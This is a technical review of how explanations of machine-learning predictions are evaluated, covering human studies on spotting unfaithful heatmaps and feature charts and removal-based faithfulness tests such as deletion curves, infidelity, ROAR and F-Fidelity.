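Most people can find the object in a photograph without knowing which part of it matters. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used pictures of leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape, so viewers have to rely on details such as the veins and the edge. Few people could say whether a heatmap should highlight a leaf's tip or its base.

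A heatmap shows which part of the picture the model used only if the heatmap is faithful, which is what the viewer is trying to check. If it highlights the sofa instead of the cat, the viewer can't tell whether the model used the sofa or the heatmap is wrong.

A wrong heatmap can still highlight the object. Edge-like maps trace the object's outline regardless of what the network has learned, and a map that always highlights the centre of the picture usually covers it. A faithful heatmap misses the object whenever the model relies on the background. Colin and colleagues used a network that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow or grass behind them. A heatmap that covered the dog's face would look right but be wrong about what that network used.

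### One hundred heatmaps

In a hypothetical set of 100 heatmaps, 30 are unfaithful and 70 are faithful. A viewer who rejects every heatmap that misses the object would reject 6 of the unfaithful ones, along with 14 faithful ones that miss it because the model used the background.

| | Misses the object | Lies on the object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Faithful | 14 | 56 | 70 |
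| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The viewer rejects 6 of the 30 unfaithful maps, a hit rate of 20%, and 14 of the 70 faithful ones, a false-alarm rate of 20%. Because the rates are equal, the viewer's judgment gives no information about whether a map is faithful. Unfaithful maps make up 30% of both the 20 rejected maps and the 80 accepted ones. The viewer judges 62 maps correctly, fewer than the 70 that someone would get right by accepting all 100 without looking.

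The result depends on how often the model uses the background. In the next table, the 30 unfaithful maps stay the same, and only the number of faithful maps that miss the object changes.

| Faithful maps that miss the object | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Unfaithful share of rejected maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 70 | 20% | 3% | 75% |
| 14 of 70 | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 35 of 70 | 20% | 50% | 15% |

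If the model hardly ever uses the background, a map that misses the object is probably wrong. If it uses the background half the time, maps that lie on the object are more likely to be wrong, because 24 of those 59 are unfaithful. The viewer has to know how often the model uses the background to tell which row applies, but people often look at heatmaps to find that out.

The check works against errors that are unrelated to the picture. If an explainer put its bright spot in a random place, and the object filled a quarter of the picture, about three-quarters of the unfaithful maps would miss the object, so the check would catch most of them. It fails when errors follow the picture's own structure, as they do in edge-like maps.

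### Checking a bar chart against the column names

For a table, viewers can check whether each bar in the explanation agrees with what they know about the column. This is easier than checking individual pixels in an image, because people expect a column such as debt to affect the prediction in a certain direction but have no such expectation for a single pixel.

A column name can also help people explain away almost any bar. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues describe a data scientist who approved of a model that predicted higher incomes for widowed people, reasoning that they were more likely to inherit. If the bar had pointed the other way, the same person could have said that widowed people have lost a partner's support. Jalali and colleagues hid the column names from their participants to prevent this kind of reasoning.

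People who know a subject well may have firmer expectations, so a loan officer might well catch a reversed sign. Suppose she firmly expects a particular sign for four of the ten columns in a chart, the model matches all four expectations, and the explainer reverses one of the ten bars at random. She can catch the error 40% of the time. If the explainer keeps every sign but gets the sizes of the bars wrong, as in the loan example, checking the signs won't reveal the error.

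A viewer may also reject a faithful chart of a model that behaves in ways she doesn't expect, such as the one that relied on patients' ID numbers. So for both tables and images, how useful the check is depends on how often the model behaves as the viewer expects.

These arguments don't settle whether errors are easier to see in explanations for images or for tables, because photographs have an object that everyone can find and tables have named features with expected signs. Experiments with people give some evidence, though most measured something other than whether people could spot a wrong explanation.

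### What people learn from heatmaps of photographs

Colin and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help people predict what a model will do, in experiments with 1,150 online workers. Each person studied 15 pictures in three rounds of five, along with the model's predictions and, in most groups, heatmaps. After each round they predicted the model's answers for seven new pictures, this time without heatmaps. The researchers scored each kind of heatmap by its utility:

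$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy of people who trained with the heatmaps}}{\text{accuracy of people who trained without heatmaps}}$$

A utility above 1 means the heatmaps helped. One group saw heatmaps that were unfaithful by design, because they were made without the model, by a program that marks the parts of a picture likely to catch the eye. The pictures showed huskies and wolves, leaves, and two similar species of fox.

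| Heatmaps during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-catching regions, no model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies and wolves. After the last round, people who had seen its maps correctly predicted 84% of the network's answers, compared with 63% for people who had seen no maps. Being able to tell a husky from a wolf couldn't have helped them much, because the network was wrong on half the pictures. The best evidence of the network's rule was in the maps that highlighted areas away from the animal, so people could not have learned the rule from the maps if they had rejected those.

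The unfaithful maps made little difference. Colin and colleagues suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the maps helped slightly with the leaves, and the two losses were small. A utility near 1 is also hard to interpret because nobody asked participants whether the maps seemed wrong. They may have noticed that the maps were useless and ignored them, or they may have believed the maps, which marked places they would have looked at anyway.

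None of the heatmaps helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If a map highlights the ears, the viewer can't tell whether the network responded to their shape, size or colour. In their data, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. A viewer may therefore have no rule to check a heatmap against, even if it is perfectly faithful.

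A smaller experiment used pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and the animal's name as a caption in the other. The researchers trained one network to rely only on the animal and another to rely only on the caption. They checked this by testing each network on each half alone. The caption network was right 98% of the time with only the caption and 50% with only the animal. Sixteen people then saw pictures with a prediction and a heatmap, and had to say which half the network had used.

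Participants were right 47% of the time with gradient maps (15 of 32 answers), 50% with a smoothed version of the gradient (16 of 32) and 53% with Integrated Gradients (17 of 32), no better than guessing. With a fourth kind of map, they were right 88% of the time (28 of 32). The designers had fitted that map to the effect of altering the left or right half of the picture, so it was well suited to the question.

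In this experiment, a heatmap highlighting the bird would look sensible for both networks, but it would be wrong for the one that used the caption. People did well when the map accurately showed how the networks differed, and did no better than guessing when it didn't. The result doesn't show whether they realized the map was uninformative, because someone who misread it would also be right about half the time.

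In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen (2021) had people classify photographs with help from an AI system and heatmaps. The heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the most similar pictures from the training data. On dog breeds, people who worked with the AI and its heatmaps did worse than the AI alone. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the heatmaps, since people might have overruled the AI's correct answers without them too.

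Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that people in Nguyen's experiment often succeeded even when a heatmap was badly placed, which suggests that they recognized what was in the picture. This weakens the case that image errors are easy to see. People who already know the answer have little reason to examine the map, and their success can hide how bad it was.

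Baer and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Morrison and colleagues gave people deliberately wrong explanations. The participants classified birds with AI support, and some of the explanations contradicted the pictures. People classified fewer birds correctly with the wrong explanations, and non-experts' accuracy fell most. The simplest reading is that non-experts missed the errors, but accuracy could also have fallen because people noticed them, stopped trusting the AI altogether and rejected its correct answers too. Experts may have done better because they spotted the errors or because they needed less help.

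### Heatmaps that slide off their target

Baer and colleagues wanted a task in which people couldn't rely on prior knowledge, so they used artificial curves of 200 points instead of photographs. Each curve was a random wiggle with one added feature 30 points long, a peak for class A or a valley for class B. The wiggle had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people couldn't find the added feature by eye. A heatmap over the curve marked its location.

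The researchers simulated an AI that always followed the peak-or-valley rule, rather than training a model, so they knew exactly where a correct heatmap should be. They made worse heatmaps by sliding the highlighted region sideways. In the four versions, 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted region covered the true feature. Colour, smoothness and noise were the same in all four.

Each of the 200 participants saw only one version. They predicted which class the AI would assign to each of 20 curves and learned the right answer after each one, then did the same for 20 new curves without feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Afterwards, they rated how strongly they agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

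| Correctness of the heatmaps | Participants | Average accuracy | Agreed that they understood the AI | Named the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 59% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | – | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 40% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 37% | 2 |

The dash marks a percentage that Baer and colleagues don't give in their text. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, because the true change could have been anything from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. Accuracy did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%, probably because people at 70% were already close to guessing. Yet at 70%, the highlighted region still covered 21 of the feature's 30 points. Baer and colleagues can't tell whether such maps contained too little information or drew attention to the wrong part of the curve.

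Of the 51 people with perfect heatmaps, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, while many of the others stayed near chance, a split the averages don't show. With the 70% and 55% heatmaps, nobody got more than 15 right. Even among the 23 successful participants, only 12 named the correct rule, while 9 described a different one and 2 reported no pattern.

Baer and colleagues report that people's sense of understanding fell more gradually than their performance. This is true if performance is measured as the gain over guessing, which shrank from 19 points to 2.5, a loss of 87%, while the share of people who felt they understood the AI fell by just over a third. In percentage points, however, that share fell more than accuracy did, by 22 points compared with 16.5. It is more telling that over a third of the people with the worst heatmaps thought they understood the AI when the group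 as a whole could barely predict it. With correct heatmaps, people who gave higher ratings tended to predict better, with correlations of .28 to .43. In the other groups, most of these correlations were close to zero.

This experiment measured understanding and didn't ask people to judge whether a heatmap was wrong. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could compare a good map with a bad one. The only clue that a map was wrong was the feedback during the first 20 curves, and a person whose predictions kept failing could blame the map, the AI or the difficulty of the task. The low ratings in the worse groups suggest that some people sensed a problem, but not that they knew what caused it.

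The result is also limited to one kind of error, in which the highlighted region shifted sideways intact. Real explainers may also scatter scores or reverse signs. The curves had no recognizable object or column names, so they don't resemble a photograph of a cat or a loan application. They are most like images that the viewer can't interpret without help.

### Bar charts with the wrong names

The survey by Kaur and colleagues came closer to testing whether people notice errors in explanations of predictions on tables. They recruited 197 people with experience of machine learning and showed them explanations of a model that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. About half saw genuine charts. The others saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the column names, so that the columns with the smallest contributions appeared to be the most important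 and those with the largest appeared to be the least important. Some charts came from SHAP and others from a generalized additive model, whose own curves serve as the explanation.

This is a large error, because it would present features that hardly affected a model's prediction as the main reasons for it. Yet people who saw the rearranged charts were about as confident that the explanations were reasonable as people who saw the genuine ones.

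However, people who saw the rearranged names were less confident that the model was reasonable, and the drop was statistically clear for both kinds of chart. Something must have looked odd to them, but they blamed the model, which was about 90% accurate. If the researchers had asked only about the model, they might have concluded that people were good at spotting wrong explanations.

Even this suspicion had little effect on how people rated the model. About two-thirds of all participants thought it was ready for use, and rearranging the names made no significant difference to that rating. Few people in any group mentioned doubts about the data, the model or the tool. One person who had seen rearranged SHAP charts said it "makes actual sense" that a married, college-educated white man or woman with a full-time private job would earn a lot, which is plausible whether or not the model used those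 columns.

Many participants didn't know what the bars measured. When the researchers asked them to describe the score axis in the charts for single predictions, 5.6% described it accurately and 54.6% showed no understanding of it. People with more machine learning experience tended to be less confident that the explanations were reasonable, but the correlation was weak, at −0.17. It is also little evidence that they were better at detecting wrong explanations, because a person could doubt true and false charts equally.

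Before the survey, Kaur and colleagues had watched 11 data scientists use genuine charts of faulty data. The researchers had changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the model learned that 38-year-olds earn unusually well, and the charts showed a spike at that age. Only four of the 11 expressed doubt. Another said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Accepting the chart was correct, because it accurately showed what the model had learned from the faulty data. But people who accept a strange spike because a chart shows it are unlikely to reject a false chart that looks ordinary.

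Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) found a possible reason in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They asked 119 machine learning practitioners questions about a data set and a model. Those who had charts from standard explanation tools spent about a fifth as long as those without them, and their answers were 17% less accurate. The researchers think people settle for an answer that seems good enough. Interactive tools, which the researchers had hoped would make people think harder, didn't help either. The results suggest that a chart can discourage the checking that would expose a false explanation, although the experiment didn't include any false explanations.

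### Fraud analysts and random explanations

Experts who work with a table every day may notice more. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, worked with three professional fraud analysts at an online retailer. The analysts reviewed real card transactions that a random forest had scored for risk, and approved, declined or escalated each one to a senior colleague. In some stages they also saw an explainer's six top-ranked features, colored green or red to show the direction of each feature's effect.

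The researchers used three real explainers (LIME and two methods designed for decision trees) and two kinds of false explanation. One kind listed features picked at random, and the other listed features that could hardly matter, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or the last two digits of an internet address. Each arm of the experiment covered 500 transactions.

| What the analysts saw besides the transaction | Correct decisions | Escalated |
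|---|---|---|
| Risk score only | 82.2% | 2.2% |
| Risk score and real explanations | 80.9–83.2% | 2.6–3.2% |
| Risk score and random features | 82.7% | 1.2% |
| Risk score and irrelevant features | 81.2% | 1.6% |

After each decision, the analysts rated how confident they were and whether they had enough information. Both ratings were significantly lower with the false explanations than with the real ones. The information rating was even lower than when the analysts saw no explanation, although they still had the transaction details and the risk score. The analysts evidently reacted to the content of the explanations and not just to their presence.

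This result, which concerns a table, is the best evidence in any of these experiments that people can tell false explanations from real ones. But the irrelevant features were deliberately absurd, so an analyst could find them unhelpful without knowing anything about the model. The random features are a better test, though a random choice from a long list of columns will often include some absurd ones too. An explainer that named sensible columns in the wrong order would be harder to catch. The researchers also didn't check whether the real explanations were faithful to the model, so some of those may have been wrong as well.

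The order of the stages may have affected the ratings. All three analysts saw the false explanations last, after working with the real ones, which may have made the contrast obvious. Someone who saw the random ones first might have rated them higher. But ratings had generally risen during the experiment, so the drop at the end wasn't simply due to tiredness.

Although the analysts doubted the false explanations, they made about as many correct decisions with them as with the real ones, and they escalated no more cases. They may have learned by then to ignore all explanations, in which case noticing the errors would not have helped. The real explanations hadn't improved their decisions, and two of the three explainers had slowed them down by about 15 seconds per transaction.

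### Text that describes the wrong prediction

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested an error that a careful reader could catch without knowing the model. The model forecast a French household's weekly electricity use from nine table columns, such as use in earlier weeks and the number of public holidays. For each of 60 weeks, a language model turned the forecast and its SHAP scores into a short text. In the mismatched condition, the correct scores appeared beside a text about a different week.

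The readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, rather than people. The same models had written the texts. They guessed how far off each forecast was by choosing from four ranges of error, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Text beside the SHAP scores | Correct guesses | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| About the same week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| About a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

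The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Matching text raised confidence significantly. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that any text raises confidence, whatever its content, but the rise with mismatched text was not quite significant (p = .051). The experiment also did not ask the models whether the text and the scores agreed, so they could have noticed the mismatch, ignored the text and guessed from the numbers.

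In another of their tests, the models had to flag unreliable forecasts. The researchers had altered the inputs for some weeks so that the forecasts were badly off, and the texts accurately described the resulting SHAP scores. The models flagged 30% of the altered cases and 5% of the normal ones without the texts, compared with 15% and 1.7% with them. The gap between the two rates fell from 25 points to about 13, so the texts made the models less likely to flag forecasts and worse at telling altered cases from normal ones. The errors were in the forecasts rather than the explanations, but the result shows how a fluent explanation can make a bad output look normal.

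Lukassen and colleagues present these results as analogies to human behaviour and say that tests with people are still needed. Two language models reading about one household can't show what a person would notice in a bar chart. For evidence about people, Lukassen and colleagues cite work by Shymanski and colleagues, whose users were as satisfied with explanations that had no useful content as with explanations they could act on. Satisfaction doesn't show whether people detected an error, but people who are satisfied with a wrong explanation have little reason to look further.

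### Comparing tables with images

None of these experiments tested detection on both tables and images, and comparing results across them is risky because they differ in almost everything else. Colin and colleagues had online workers predict a model's answers, Kaur and colleagues had data scientists rate charts, and Amarasinghe and colleagues observed three specialists doing their own jobs. The errors also differed in severity, since swapping the most and least important columns is far more serious than shifting a heatmap sideways by 15% of its width.

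Trained people sometimes notice errors in bar charts, but not reliably. The fraud analysts gave false explanations lower ratings, while data scientists were as confident in rearranged charts as in genuine ones. The evidence on heatmaps is weaker. People learned little from maps unrelated to the model, but no image experiment here asked them to accept or reject a map. The belief that errors are easier to see in images therefore rests on the argument about objects, which fails whenever models use the background or wrong maps follow the picture.

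To compare tables and images directly, researchers would show the same people faithful and unfaithful explanations for both, and ask separately whether each explanation accurately describes the model and whether the model is any good. The errors would have to be equally large for tables and images. Researchers could arrange this by using models whose true feature contributions they can calculate, and matching the distance between the true and false scores. They would also have to choose between participants who know the subject matter and participants who don't, because a radiologist with an X-ray and a loan officer with a credit file each know things that a stranger doesn't.

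Such an experiment would need many judgments. The quantity of interest is the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate on images, minus the same gap on tables. It combines four rates. If each rate comes from n independent judgments, the standard error of the result is at most

$$\sqrt{4 \cdot \frac{0.25}{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 100 judgments of each kind, the margin of error could be up to 20 percentage points, so only a very large difference between tables and images would be detectable. Narrowing the margin to 5 points could take about 1,600 judgments of each kind, and more if each person judged many explanations, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

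## Tests that remove or alter features

A tester who can run the model can check an explanation by changing features and measuring the effect on the prediction, rather than judging how the explanation looks. If a chart ranks income as the most important column for an applicant, replacing her income with an ordinary value should change the prediction more than replacing any other column. Removal tests score explanations on this basis. Unlike white-box checks, they don't require knowing the features' true contributions, so they work on large networks and ordinary photographs.

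### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the features by their scores, highest first.
2. Replace the top feature with an uninformative value, such as the column's average or a black pixel, and run the model.
3. Replace the next feature as well, and continue until none of the original values remain.
4. Plot the output against the share of features replaced, and calculate the area under the curve.

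With a good ranking the output falls early, so a smaller area is better. An insertion test starts from an input made entirely of replacement values and restores the highest-ranked features first, so a larger area is better. Jia and colleagues write the two areas for an image as

$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 P(c \mid x_{\setminus q})\,dq \qquad \text{Insertion} = \int_0^1 P(c \mid x_{q})\,dq$$

P is the model's probability for class c, its original prediction. The image $x_{\setminus q}$ lacks the top-ranked fraction q of the pixels, and $x_q$ has only those pixels.

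In the loan example, the applicant's score was 1.0 above the average, with true contributions of +2.0 for income, −1.5 for debt and +0.5 for age. The wrong chart showed +0.5, −0.5 and +1.0. Setting a column to its average removes its true contribution, whatever the chart shows.

| Columns replaced | True chart's order: income, age, debt | Wrong chart's order: age, income, debt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
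| One | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Two | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

If straight lines join the points, the area is −0.67 for the true chart and −0.17 for the wrong one. For insertion, the areas are 1.67 and 1.17. The true chart therefore does better on both tests, although a viewer could not tell the two apart.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and prediction gaps

Other tests replace a fixed set of features instead of drawing a whole curve. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025), which studies explanations of text models, uses two measures from DeYoung and colleagues. If r is the set of top-ranked features and m is the model's probability for a class, then for one input

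$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing the top features, so it should be large. Sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else, so it should be small. When only the top feature is removed from the loan score, comprehensiveness is 2.0 for the true chart and 0.5 for the wrong one.

The prediction gap on important features, or PGI, uses random noise. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines it as the average size of the change in the output when noise alters the top-ranked features:

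$$\text{PGI} = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[\,|f(x) - f(x')|\,\bigr]$$

Here x′ is a noisy copy of x. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) applies the same test to the lowest-ranked features, and a smaller gap is better. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examines both measures on tables.

Even on the loan example, PGU can give the wrong chart a better result than the true one. Suppose the tester sets the two lowest-ranked columns to their averages instead of adding noise. The true chart ranks debt and age lowest, and replacing them raises the score by 1.0. The wrong chart ranks income and debt lowest, and their effects mostly cancel, so the score changes by only 0.5, and PGU counts a smaller change as better.

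### Infidelity

All these tests use only the ranking of the scores, so they ignore errors in size that leave the ranking intact. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that uses the scores themselves:

$$\text{INFD}(\Phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\Phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The tester subtracts a random alteration I from the input x. Φ holds the explanation's score per unit of each feature, so the predicted change in output is $I^{\top}\Phi$. The actual change is f(x) − f(x − I). Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes, and 0 is perfect.

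For a chart of contributions, the predicted change is the sum of the bars for the replaced columns. The next table adds two more false charts of the same loan. Its infidelity values come from replacing one column at a time, and PGI again uses averages instead of noise.

| Chart (income, debt, age) | Deletion area | PGI, top column | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: +2.0, −1.5, +0.5 | −0.67 | 2.0 | 0 |
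| Wrong order: +0.5, −0.5, +1.0 | −0.17 | 0.5 | 1.17 |
| Wrong sizes: +1.2, −0.7, +0.5 | −0.67 | 2.0 | 0.43 |
| Reversed signs: −2.0, +1.5, −0.5 | 1.67 | 2.0 | 8.67 |

Only infidelity detects the chart with the wrong sizes, which would show the applicant losing 0.7 points because of her debt when she lost 1.5. PGI also fails to detect the reversed signs because it ranks columns by the length of their bars and does not use the direction of the change.

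The result depends on which alterations the tester chooses. If the tester always replaced all three columns together, the chart with the wrong order and the chart with the wrong sizes would both get a perfect 0, because the bars in each add up to 1.0. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that if the only alteration is a fixed move to a baseline, every explanation that satisfies completeness gets the lowest infidelity. The test then checks only whether the scores add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. For images, they suggest removing random square patches, because removing scattered pixels loses little information while their neighbours remain.

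### When either feature is enough

Suppose a lender's model outputs the larger of two scaled columns, income and savings, so f = max(x₁, x₂), and both equal 1. Setting only one of them to 0 leaves the output at 1. Setting both to 0 lowers it to 0, so together they decide the prediction.

Removing one feature at a time would suggest that neither income nor savings matters. If the table also has a column for shoe size, which the model ignores, a chart with income at the top and a chart with shoe size at the top both have a comprehensiveness of 0. Sufficiency separates the two charts, because keeping only income leaves the output at 1, a drop of 0, while keeping only shoe size gives an output of 0, a drop of 1. Removing the top two columns also separates them if the first chart ranks both income and savings above shoe size.

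Infidelity can even give the better score to the worse explanation. The Shapley rule gives income and savings 0.5 each, while a chart made by removing one column at a time gives both 0. If the tester also removes one column at a time, the chart of zeros has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley scores have an infidelity of 0.25. If the tester removes both together, the Shapley scores have an infidelity of 0 and the chart of zeros has an infidelity of 1. No pair of scores correctly predicts the effects of all three removals, because income and savings interact and each prediction is only a sum of scores.

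### Inputs unlike anything in the data

When removing a feature changes a prediction, the cause may be the lost information or the model's lack of training on inputs altered in that way. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this lack of training matters for photographs. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. A network trained on intact pictures fell from 76.68% accuracy to 0.5% on the altered ones. Networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognise the pictures was evidently still there, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

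An altered picture usually looks altered, since few photographs contain grey or black patches. In a table, each replacement value may be ordinary while the row is impossible. For example, if an applicant has 40 years of employment and a tester replaces their age with the average age of 38, the row describes someone who started work before birth. The tester would have to compare columns to notice the error. An average can also be impossible by itself, as when a yes-or-no column coded as 1 or 0 gets the value 0.4.

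Replacing a feature with 0 doesn't always produce a strange input, however. Jia and colleagues tested classifiers of wafer maps, which show the working and faulty chips on a disc of silicon. In these maps 0 already means background, so replacing a faulty chip with 0 is closer to a real removal than blacking out part of a photograph.

A more realistic replacement can restore the information the tester meant to remove. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) mentions inpainting, in which a generative model fills the hole with plausible pixels, to keep images within the distribution. But if the generator redraws a cat's missing ear, the classifier loses little evidence. The same thing happens in the table that stores a temperature twice. If the tester removes the first column and fills it in from rows with the same value in the second column, the original number returns, so the prediction doesn't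 change even though the model uses only the first column.

### How the replacement value reverses a ranking

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran deletion tests on more than 15 explainers, using one ImageNet classifier and over 2,000 images. They replaced pixels with zeros, averages, noise, shuffled pixels and other values, and the ranking of the explainers depended on which replacement they used.

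The cause appears even in a linear model such as f = x₁ + 3x₂, with x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 5 and setting x₂ to 0 lowers it by 3, so this test favours an explanation that ranks x₁ first. Adding the same amount of noise to each feature changes the output three times as much through x₂, so that test favours one that ranks x₂ first. Gradient × input gives the first ranking and the gradient gives the second, and both are exact. Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models, setting features to zero favours gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and two explainers that hide parts of the input, while adding uniform noise favours the gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

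Jia and colleagues found that the result on the wafer maps reversed when they blurred the top-ranked pixels instead of setting them to 0. They explained the vision transformer with attention rollout, which combines the network's attention weights across its layers, and the other networks with Grad-CAM. The table gives deletion areas, where lower is better.

| Network and explainer | Zeros | Blur |
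|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin transformer, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

The vision transformer went from clearly best to nearly worst. Jia and colleagues think the blur leaves enough of a small, compact defect for the network to recognise. An explanation that marks exactly the defect's pixels would then do badly because blurring them doesn't remove the defect.

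Insertion rankings changed much less with the replacement in Picard and colleagues' tests, but this stability is no reason to trust them. About 80% of the insertion score came from steps where the picture was far from anything in the data, compared with about 20% of the deletion score. An insertion test starts from a blank or noisy image, so it mostly measures how quickly an explainer's pixels make the picture look normal again. None of the standard replacements that Picard and colleagues tried both removed the information and kept the picture realistic, and inpainting didn't solve the problem either. They propose generating a fill for each network that leaves its last-layer features close to zero, which improves the trade-off without eliminating it.

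### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), retrains the model on altered data so that the altered test pictures resemble those it was trained on. The tester runs the explainer on every training and test picture, replaces the 10% of pixels ranked most important in each with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy on the altered test pictures. The tester then repeats this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. If the explainer found the informative pixels, accuracy should fall faster than when the same share of pixels is replaced at random.

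By this standard, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings. Two other methods did much better. One averages the squared gradients from noisy copies of an image, and the other takes the variance of those gradients. The experiment covered 18 ways of ranking the pixels and required 540 altered data sets, with five networks trained on each. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR only on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, because the test requires so much computation.

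Retraining also means that the scores describe the original model while the accuracy belongs to a new one, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. With the two identical temperature columns, a faithful explanation ranks the first column highest. After that column is removed, the new model uses the second and accuracy doesn't fall, so the faithful explanation looks no better than a random one. Hooker and colleagues answer that testing at several levels of removal would reveal a sudden drop once all the redundant features are gone. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) recalculates the explanations after each round of retraining, so the second column would be removed next.

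Hooker and colleagues' demonstration of ROAR shows the same difficulty. They generated data with 16 columns, of which 4 contained information about the label, and ranked the 12 uninformative columns first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as these columns were removed. With retraining, it held until all 12 were gone, which the researchers took as proof that retraining gives the right answer. But their formula also adds shared noise to the columns, and a least-squares model like theirs uses the 12 uninformative columns to cancel it. Those columns are suppressors, like the age column that corrects a blood pressure reading. The original model depended on them, so the test without retraining was partly right about that model. ROAR correctly identified which columns a retrained model needs to stay accurate.

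For tables, *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) applied ROAR to Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients and pointed out that ROAR measures which columns matter to the model's accuracy, not to any specific prediction. An applicant who wants to know why she was refused would therefore learn little from ROAR.

A retrained network can also learn from the pattern of the missing pixels. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this problem, which several groups noticed after ROAR appeared. If an explainer marks a bird exactly, removing the marked pixels leaves a grey silhouette of a bird, which the new network can recognise. Accuracy stays high, and the explainer appears to have missed the bird. Smooth maps may also have an unfair advantage. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* reports that smoothing the maps from its own explainer raised the explainer's ROAR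 result to about the level of Grad-CAM's.

Sarpong and Commey still consider retraining one of the more defensible tests because it controls for off-distribution inputs. That is a good reason to use it for questions about data, but a weaker one when someone has to explain the decisions of a model already in use.

### Fine-tuning on random removals

Later methods avoid retraining for every explainer. Eval-X, which *GOAR* also describes, trains one substitute model on images with half the pixels randomly hidden. For text, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) similarly fine-tunes the model to handle any set of missing words.

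In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) combine fine-tuning with a limit on how many features the test removes. They fine-tune the model once on inputs that lack a random share of their features, up to a fraction β. Because the removals are random, their pattern contains no information about the class. The test removes a random part of the features the explanation marks as important, but at most a fraction β of the whole input. If an explanation marks 400 of 1,000 pixels and β is 0.1, the test removes at most 100 of the 400.

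To check the tests themselves, Zheng and colleagues took explanations from two explainers and replaced increasing shares of them with noise. They assumed that noisier explanations are less faithful, so each test should rank them in order of noise. The table shows the rank correlation between each test's ranking and that order when the tests removed the important pixels, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

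| Test | CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, squared SmoothGrad | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| Random partial removal | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Plain removal and ROAR sometimes ranked pure noise above Grad-CAM. Random partial removal without fine-tuning did as well as F-Fidelity in three of the four columns, so removing less accounts for much of the improvement. When the tests removed the unimportant pixels instead, all four methods found the correct order every time.

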